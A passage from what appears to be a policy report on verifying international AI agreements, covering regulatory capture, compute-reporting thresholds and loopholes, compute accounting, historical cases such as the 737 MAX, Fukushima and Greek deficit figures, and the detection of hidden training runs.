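| Status | 7 | Presenting the people who build AI as the only real experts |
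| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Experts mentioned direct incentives less often. Four named donations and gifts as important, and they disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered. Some expected this to grow once there were rules to enforce, because a company's success could then depend on how an agency interpreted one line of law.

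Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of those thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. This suggests that corrosive capture is the more likely danger in AI, although Stigler's version of capture dominates public debate.

The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and showed them a list of channels before asking which mattered. Most interviewees did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy. No jurisdiction they discussed was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, so the study is better evidence of how companies shape laws than of how they might shape a licence.

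A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has a much larger sample but a different weakness. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most often attempts to shape the debate and contentious readings of existing law. The instances come from news articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Journalists report speeches and lawsuits, but they would rarely hear of a regulator quietly dropping a test. Many of the instances also wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without evidence that the influence had changed a policy.

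### Companies that choose their own auditors

A government that lacks engineers may let private auditors do the checking, and the United States is moving in this direction. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should look for. An auditor that wants to keep its client also has a reason to avoid harsh findings.

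A more permanent body may follow. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of release in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

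*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by three former officials and policy researchers, compares developers who pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber those from the industry, but the public members can have conflicts of interest too. The paper proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but allowing no industry money for the work of defining what "safe" means. It also predicts that allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. A regime that relied on members' own licences would face the same objection.

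Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, defends letting developers choose their certifier. Under his scheme, a government commission would license several private certifiers, and a developer that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He foresees that developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so the commission could revoke a certifier's licence if its negligence were discovered, and all its clients would lose their protection at once. A careful company would then avoid a certifier that also served careless ones.

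Threatening to revoke a certifier's licence is clever, but the penalty may be too severe to use. If one certifier served the three largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, so a government might well prefer to issue a warning. The threat also depends on somebody discovering the certifier's negligence, which could take a major accident.

The case for delegation is still strong, because companies know their own models far better than any official does and can pay higher salaries. Ball notes that the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has outdated computers and too little money, even though both parties often support its work. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the same dependence as a danger, because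 policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant companies for help. Both views are right, and a regulator that refused to speak to developers would probably write useless tests.

A sensible compromise would let companies run many of the tests but not choose their auditors. The regulator could assign an auditor from an approved list and pay it from a levy on all developers. Auditors might still hope for jobs at the companies they inspect, but they would no longer risk losing the next contract by writing an unwelcome report.

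### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how delegation can go wrong even in a rich country with an experienced regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing, these employees could approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines affected its handling, so Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

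Neither airline was American, and the first airline to carry passengers on the MAX was Malaysian. Aviation authorities generally rely heavily on the regulator in a manufacturer's home country, because few of them could repeat the whole examination themselves. Under jurisdictional certification, members of an AI regime would rely on one another's regulators in much the same way.

In June 2019 the FAA set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification, with experts from NASA and from the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019). The panel's October report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority, according to Insurance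 Journal (2019). The FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AIN, 2019).

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further and blamed "regulatory capture on the part of the FAA". The staff had investigated for 18 months and collected about 600,000 pages of records. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, although federal guidelines assumed a response within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA and was not required to. Some of the employees acting for the FAA also failed to pass on safety concerns, including one that an employee had raised inside Boeing in 2016 (Business Jet Traveler).

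By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of capture is good but incomplete. Aviation law defines the public interest, and the certification plainly failed to serve it. The pressure on employees shows that Boeing acted to influence decisions made in the FAA's name. It is less clear whether the FAA examined MCAS so little mainly because of Boeing's efforts or because it lacked specialists. The FAA seems to have suffered both capture and some hollowing out, and each probably made the other worse.

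Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Other members of an AI regime might also be told that a licence complied with the rules, and that might be true. Foreign authorities stopped relying on the FAA only after the second crash, but then they did so very quickly. China grounded the aircraft the day after that crash, two days before the FAA did. The panel then needed only about four months to identify the main failures, with the FAA's co-operation.

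### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In June 2007, before the Fukushima disaster, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of foreign experts to review Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power through its energy agency.

The IAEA's mission report was largely favourable. The team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. It recommended clarifying how NISA and a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, divided their work, particularly in writing safety guides. It also advised NISA to keep its relations with industry frank and open yet formal, and to deal more systematically with accidents beyond those that plants were designed to withstand. The team judged NISA to be effectively independent of the energy agency and suggested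 only that the law could make this clearer.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the accident was man-made and that the regulators had come to serve the interests of the companies they supervised.

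The commission's evidence comes close to the standard that Carpenter and Moss later set. Plant operators had worked through their trade federation to resist or delay stricter safety rules, partly because the rules might interrupt operations and help people who were suing the operators. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked operators to draft the reasons its guidance did not need to cover a long loss of power. NISA and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause such a loss, but NISA made no rule to prevent it.

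The IAEA team noticed some of the relevant issues, including severe accidents and relations with industry, but it did not find regulatory capture. It spent about a week in Japan at the government's invitation, whereas the parliamentary commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and obtained internal documents. A peer review like the IAEA's can establish whether a regulator has legal powers and sensible procedures, but private dealings with companies are much harder to see.

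Comparing Japan's practice with a baseline might not have helped either. The request to the operators was made years before NISA opened in 2001, so the habits of deference were older than the agency. A regime that used Japan's practice in 2001 as the baseline would have recorded capture as normal. By the definition used here, this was probably more a bad starting point than a case of backsliding.

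### Approval rates and retests

Other members cannot reliably spot a captured regulator by the share of applications it approves, because companies decide whether to apply and usually know what the regulator wants. Suppose a strict regulator approves 19 of its 20 applications, or 95%, because developers with weak evidence stayed away or withdrew after an informal conversation. A lax regulator might also approve 95%, including some unsound applications. A regulator captured by established companies might approve only 60%, because it turns newcomers away.

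Retesting models that already have licences would be more informative. Independent experts could pick licences at random and repeat the safety tests. If each licence has a 10% chance of being unsound and a retest always exposes the fault, the chance that 20 retests find at least one unsound licence is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

The result depends heavily on how many licences there are to retest.

| Chance that a licence is unsound | 3 retests | 10 retests | 20 retests |
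|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | more than 99% |

These figures are optimistic, because real tests miss some unsound licences. If a retest exposes only half of them, a true rate of 10% gives the results in the 5% row. One unsound licence wouldn't prove capture, since honest regulators make mistakes. Experts would have to ask whether the mistakes usually favoured the same companies, and whether those companies had pressed for the decisions.

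Many countries would have too few licences for retests to reveal much about the regulator. If one licensed model in ten is unsound, retesting three would find an unsound one only 27% of the time. Suppose that an honest regulator gets 5% of its licences wrong and a captured one 30%. Three clean retests are only about 2.5 times as likely under the honest regulator as under the captured one, whereas 20 clean retests are about 450 times as likely. The three retests would still be worth doing, because they would show whether the models now in use are safe. But visitors would learn more about the regulator from its files. Three licences might involve 60 separate decisions about which tests to require, which results to accept and which conditions to waive, and the visitors could check who had asked for each one.

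## Weakened reporting of computing power

A regulator can only license training runs it knows about, and it would learn of most runs from reports that developers file. A member could therefore undermine its licensing without changing any licences, by letting those reports become rarer, vaguer or less accurate. No international regime collects such reports yet, so the evidence comes from three AI laws, from verification methods that researchers have designed but mostly not built, and from nuclear inspections and the European Union's budget statistics, two older systems in which states report on themselves.

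### What a compute report contains

A regime would need reports of both capacity and use. A capacity report lists the AI chips in a data centre, with their type, number, location and owner. A use report covers how the chips were used, such as a training run's total FLOP, its dates and the developer responsible. Use reports are hard to check on their own, because nobody can tell whether a list of runs is complete unless they know how many runs the chips could have done.

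Data centre owners would normally report capacity, and developers would report use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the chips then checks the notification before it grants access. This produces accounts from two companies, but only if the developer rents its chips. Google and Meta own large data centres, so for much of their training they would be confirming their own reports. The board adds that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

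A developer can work out a run's total FLOP in two ways, according to guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published with formulas and examples. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved, which is the formula for training time turned around. The other works for most language models and needs no information about chips:

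total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. An inspector with the figures for both methods could compare the results, so a developer that wanted to understate the computation used in a run would have to falsify both sets of figures consistently.

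### Three reporting duties

Governments have attached reporting duties to compute thresholds in at least three laws or orders.

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duty | Report training plans, security and test results; report large clusters | Notify the Commission within two weeks; document compute and energy use | Publish safety documents and report serious incidents |
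| Capacity reports | Yes | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was the only one of the three to cover capacity. It required companies to report the location and total power of any cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finalized the rules.

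The federal government now relies on voluntary arrangements. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in June, encourages developers to give the government access to cutting-edge models 30 days before release, and Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days. The order also forbids federal agencies to impose licensing. The move to voluntary arrangements, like the renaming of the AI Safety Institute, was not backsliding, because no treaty prohibited it. If a treaty had required compute reports, revoking the order that mandated them would have come close to open defection. A government that wanted to remain in good standing would have kept that order and let the reports deteriorate.

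In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, or when the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission decides (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Providers must also document the compute and energy they used, but the AI Office sees these documents only if it asks. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

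California uses its threshold mainly to decide which developers the law covers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). But developers don't have to regularly report their compute to the state. Neither law now in force would let a regulator add up the declared runs and compare them with the chips available.

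### An allowance of 30%

The Commission's guidelines let a provider use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.3×10^25. The Commission allows this partly because providers often have to estimate before training ends.

The allowance matters most near the threshold. If 10,000 H100s train a model for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, the run uses about 1.04×10^25 FLOP and the provider has to notify the Commission. If the provider assumes 35% instead, its estimate for the same run falls to 9.1×10^24 and it doesn't have to notify. The provider has to document its assumptions, so the AI Office could later ask why it chose 35%, but officials would need a reason to look at a model that nobody had reported.

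The allowance would matter even more for a whole country. If every developer understated its runs as far as the guidelines permit, the reports would omit about 23% of the compute they used. Honest errors would partly cancel out over many runs, but deliberate understatements would add up. An estimate within 30% is accurate enough to decide which models deserve attention, but far too imprecise to show that nobody has diverted a few per cent of a country's chips.

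The reported total also depends on which computing power the provider counts. Under the guidelines, a provider that generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, experiments that only informed its researchers, and the training of a parent model used in distillation, where a new model learns from an existing one's outputs. A company could use 5×10^25 FLOP to train a parent model that it never sells, then produce a capable smaller model with 5×10^24 FLOP and stay below the threshold. This would not work if the parent model were itself covered. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the AI Act, and the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market. A government that favoured its developers could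 quietly adopt a narrower reading that leaves the parent model out.

### Weakening a duty that stays in law

A government can make a reporting duty less useful in at least six ways without repealing it. Each could also have an honest reason, which makes them attractive to a government that wants to backslide.

| Change | What other members stop seeing | Possible honest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Runs between the old figure and the new one | The old figure now catches ordinary models |
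| Narrow what counts | Fine-tuning, generated data or parent models | Training methods have changed |
| Exempt defence or research | Any run that a ministry or university takes over | Military secrecy, academic freedom |
| Postpone deadlines | Runs completed in the meantime | Technical standards are late |
| Accept unaudited estimates | Errors in the figures | Too few inspectors |
| Report only national totals | Errors at individual data centres | Trade secrets |

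An exemption for defence is probably the most dangerous, because it has no upper limit. If the threshold rose from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, a training run of 10^27 would still have to be reported, but a defence ministry could exempt a run of any size by taking it over. The AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU member could exempt a project by reserving it for those purposes, without amending the Act.

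A less obvious way for a member to weaken reporting is to replace its separate figures for each data centre with one national total. If a member reports 20 data centres separately, inspectors can pick one at random, count its chips and compare the count with the reported figure. If it publishes only the total, they have no figure for a single site to compare with, so they can no longer check the member's reporting, even though it hasn't lied.

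Delay is often defensible. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, partly because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates. Because the EU published its reasons, outsiders can check that the standards were late.

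### Updating a threshold honestly

Thresholds have to change, and EU law requires the Commission to adjust its own when technology makes this necessary. France asked for an update in January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Support for a revision came both from these governments, which seemed to be lobbying for national champions, and from Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers concerned about AI risk, so the motives of a change's supporters don't settle whether the change is honest. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed itself, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within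 months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a sign that a model matches the most advanced ones, so it makes sense to raise the figure as the leading models grow. MIRI's proposal uses its thresholds to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. Those thresholds would have to fall, because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability each year. A government that cited better methods as a reason to raise them would be mistaken.

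A member could show its good faith by publishing a record of reasons before the change takes effect. It should include:

- the purpose of the threshold and the evidence that it no longer serves that purpose
- every run reported in the past two years that would have escaped under the new rule
- the companies and ministries that asked for the change, and the objections to it
- a date for review

The list of escaped runs would probably be the most useful item, because other members could compare it with what they already know about those models. If 30 models drop out of reporting and all are far behind the frontier, the government is probably just cutting unnecessary reporting, but other members should question the change if only three drop out and the country's largest developer made all of them. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) provides for part of this by requiring a state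 department to review the law's definitions every year and publicly recommend changes.

### Four checks

A good record of reasons says nothing about whether the figures are true. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide that problem into four checks, starting from the approach that the IAEA uses for nuclear material:

1. The member used its chips for the work it declared.
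2. The declared work follows the rules.
3. The member's declared data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. The member has no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A member that wanted to cheat would target whichever check was easiest to defeat, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. A member could also split a violation, doing half of a run in declared data centres and half in hidden ones, and stay below the limit in both. For this reason, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

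Weakened reporting mainly affects the first and third checks. A member that overstates how much compute a run used can use the excess to hide other work in the same building. Catching this requires knowing how much work the chips at a known site have done, but not searching for secret sites.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the total use of a member's declared data centres with the use that its declared work can explain. If the two nearly match, too little unexplained compute is left for a large secret run. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for compute because the alternatives are harder to trace. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space.

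Nobody can easily tell from outside how fast a chip is computing. A chip may achieve from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to work around this problem.

Inspectors could count chip-hours, using sealed electricity meters on the servers to record when the chips are active. They would then work out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

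chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of peak achieved)

A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the member declares one run of 10^26 FLOP and trains at 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run accounts for 69 million of them, or 96%. But the inspectors don't know what percentage of peak the member achieves. If they cautiously assume that a skilled developer could reach 50%, the run accounts for only 56 million, and an honest member seems to be missing almost a quarter of its chip time. If they assume 40% and the member secretly achieves 42%, it can use nearly 5% of its chips for undeclared work and its accounts will still balance.

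Inspectors could instead measure the chips' power use and estimate the number of operations from it. The relationship between the two depends on the kind of arithmetic, the movement of data in and out of memory, and even the weather. For example, Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Chips also often repeat a calculation rather than store its result, so they perform more operations than the model needs. A member could claim that operations it had spent on something else were repeated calculations. The regime could limit how much repetition it accepts as an explanation, but a tight limit would make training less efficient for honest members.

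The remaining option is for inspectors to compare a training run's physical signature, meaning its pattern of power use and data traffic over time, with the pattern they would expect from the declared work. A cheat might squeeze the declared job into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, though researchers still need to find out how practical that would be.

All three methods depend on the declared work being real. To test this, inspectors could repeat random segments of a run on computers that both sides trust and see whether they get approximately the same results.

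Much of the equipment does not exist yet. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed what engineers still had to develop, including suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, better models of how efficiently a given job can run, and tests for code and data designed to fool a check that repeats only part of a job. States would also have to build the shared computers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart also expected most verification methods to need years of research, but thought that physical access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology. For mechanisms built into AI hardware, the UN board found that expert estimates ranged from two years of work to impossible.

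If a regime did install the meters, a member could backslide in a new way, by taking longer each year to replace broken ones. The regime should therefore record the share of chips with working meters as part of the baseline.

### The missing 5%

Even good accounts would leave some use of computing power unexplained. If a member declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and can't account for 5% of their use, the unexplained use equals the work of 50,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

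| Share unaccounted for | Equivalent chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 5% | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

A year-long gap would allow six runs of 10^26 FLOP. For even one such run to take more than a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.8% of the chips' use. A given percentage also becomes less reassuring as a country buys more chips, because 5% of two million chips could do the same run in 29 days.

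The gap doesn't prove that anyone trained anything, because chips break, programmers waste time, and thousands of small jobs may be too minor to report. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or employees more closely. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the member switch off some of its clusters. A regime could also impose partial penalties for ambiguous gaps, so that a member couldn't hide a large violation among several small ones. A member whose gap grew from 2% to 5% over three years would deserve more attention than one that had always reported 5%, though both might have the same explanation.

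### Nuclear accounts

Nuclear inspectors have worked with the same problem for decades. They add up the plutonium a plant started with and received, subtract what it shipped and still has, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". This difference is almost never zero, because the plant handles plutonium in liquids and powders, and some sticks to the pipes.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about eight tonnes of plutonium annually. The agency's standard for measurement error at such plants is about 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg, or enough for ten weapons. A loss would have to be about 3.3 times as large, or some 260 kg, for the agency to have a 95% chance of noticing it with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

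In 2003 Japanese officials acknowledged a 206 kg discrepancy in the plutonium accounts of an older plant in Tokai, about 3% of the total, which had built up over 25 years. They attributed most of it to waste, radioactive decay and poor early estimates, and nobody has shown that any plutonium was stolen. But the accounts alone could not have ruled out theft, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

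Computing power is easier to account for than plutonium in one way, because inspectors can count chips exactly. It is harder in another, because missing plutonium still exists and may be found later, whereas an hour of chip time is gone once it is used. A secret training run produces only a model, which fits on a few hard drives.

### Greece's deficit figures

Greece's deficit statistics show what can happen when a member in good standing reports on itself and the recipients can't audit its reports. States that wanted to adopt the euro had to keep their annual budget deficit to 3% of gross domestic product. Greece joined in 2001 based on its 1999 figures.

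| Year of deficit | Reported | Revised | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 2004 |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 2004 |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7% | October 2009 |
| 2009 (forecast) | 3.7% | 12.5% | October 2009 |

The 2004 revisions followed an audit by a new government and a review by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Unrecorded military spending and overestimated social security surpluses were among the main causes. Members of the previous government objected that part of the change came only from recording arms purchases at a different date. A published record of reasons could have narrowed this kind of dispute.

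Eurostat was suspicious from then on. It expressed reservations about Greek figures five times, and at other times published them only after making Greece correct them. Yet it approved the 5.0% deficit reported for 2008. In October 2009 Greece sent two very different sets of figures within three weeks, the first just before an election that changed the government and the second after it. In January 2010 the European Commission reported severe irregularities, including deliberate misreporting. The final deficit for 2009 turned out to be about 15%.

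Outsiders doubted Greece's figures for years but got reliable ones only when new governments had a political reason to expose their predecessors. An AI regime couldn't count on this, particularly in states where governments rarely change. Eurostat also lacked the power to audit a government's underlying accounts. EU governments declined to grant it that power in 2005 and granted it in 2010, after the crisis had begun. The misreporting began before Greece adopted the euro, so the case is more an example of a false baseline than of a decline from real compliance.

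Statisticians might have noticed the misreporting earlier by testing the figures themselves, as Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues did in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011). They used Benford's law, which holds that in many collections of figures about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Among the euro states, the data Greece reported to Eurostat between 1999 and 2009 departed furthest from the expected pattern.

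The result is suggestive, but the study appeared after the scandal, and some country has to come last in any ranking. An unusual pattern can have an innocent cause, such as a change in accounting rules. The test would also miss the simplest way of understating compute, because if a state multiplied all its figures by 0.8, the first digits would still follow Benford's law. And the test needs far more numbers than most compute reports would contain. A member with 20 data centres should have about six capacity figures that begin with a 1, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable.

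## Large training runs hidden from the regime

Even accurate accounts of declared data centres leave out chips that a member never declared. A government or company could use these chips for a training run above the compute threshold without reporting it. No AI treaty is in force, so the evidence on this risk comes from research on how visible data centres are, from chips smuggled past American export controls, and from the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran in secret after helping to found the treaty against such weapons.

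### Whose run it is

A state may carry out a hidden run itself, for example in a defence ministry's secret data centre. A company may also carry one out while its government knows and keeps quiet, or a company or group of researchers may hide a run from their own government as well as from everyone else. In the first two cases the member is deliberately breaking its promise, while in the third its government may only be incompetent.

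*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) divides possible violators by their abilities. Secret state projects would be good at security, and the regime might not know they exist. Established AI companies are highly skilled, but well known and generally law-abiding. Rogue academics have few resources and would probably progress slowly unless they found a new approach to AI. Inspectors can monitor a known company, but somebody has to discover a secret state project before anyone can inspect it.

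All of these might look the same from abroad at first, perhaps like a building that uses too much electricity. Other members could learn more by telling the host government what they had seen. A government that knew nothing would have good reason to search the building quickly and let inspectors watch, whereas a complicit one would probably stall. It might also punish the company and pretend it hadn't known. The data centre's size is another clue to whether the government knew, because a large one needs permits and a power supply, and officials would find it hard to explain how they had missed it.

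Scher expects that search warrants would have to be international, since local authorities might go easy on a suspect or warn it. There is a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The host has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

A treaty should also say whether members are responsible for training runs they don't know about. MIRI's draft agreement would oblige each party to prohibit and prevent certain AI research, and a state that failed to notice such research would not have prevented it. The same wording applied to training runs would make a member responsible for runs it knew nothing about. An undetected run would count as backsliding if the member's regulator could once have found it but no longer can. Moving declared chips to a secret site after years of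 compliance would also count, but hiding chips from the start would not.

### What a run needs

A large run needs chips, electricity, cooling, people and time, and each of these leaves traces.

Chips are easiest to track when they are new. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Sales and shipping records show where many of the chips went.

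Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts of power. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, so a utility's records can reveal a data centre. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also have a steady load, and a state that generates its own power could keep a data centre off the public grid. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is often visible from above.

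Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the paper on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the paper on Gemini. These lists probably omit many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could use fewer people, particularly as AI takes over more of the engineering, but it would still need some to lead it and maintain the machines.

A government can partly make up for limited resources by training for longer. With a tenth of the chips, a run takes ten times as long, and the building gives off heat at a tenth of the rate. The project has to stay secret for longer, but a patient government may prefer that tradeoff.

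### Why small sites escape

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the regime's work into three problems: preventing the misuse of chips it already monitors, making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They compared eight proposals and found that these focus mostly on chips that are already monitored. They then asked which problem becomes unmanageable first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

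Finding hidden chips may be the hardest part of enforcing the regime. Inspectors monitor known sites chip by chip, so the size of a site matters little, and in the worst case they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from so few factories that members could stop production if they lost track of it. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find, because they give off weaker signs and more buildings resemble them.

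The table lists their description of each size of site and how long a training run would take there, assuming H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Visible cooling | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
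| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellites can practically detect is about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them would stand out. The 10 MW limit comes from one analysis of public images, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well have better methods. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

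Satellites could help to enforce a high compute threshold but would do very little to enforce a low one. A site just below the limit would need most of a year for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which gives other members some time to discover it by other means. The same site would need 29 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU requires notification. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's agreement would prohibit, would take three days there and 29 days at a site a tenth of the size.

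Even for a high threshold, satellites will offer less protection over time, because they detect heat and cooling equipment, and each new generation of chips does more computing for the same heat. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, in four years a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of about 65,000 H100s and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 44 days instead of 289.

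AI chips are easier to trace to their owners than to the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85% aren't necessarily hidden. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to unidentified owners in China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

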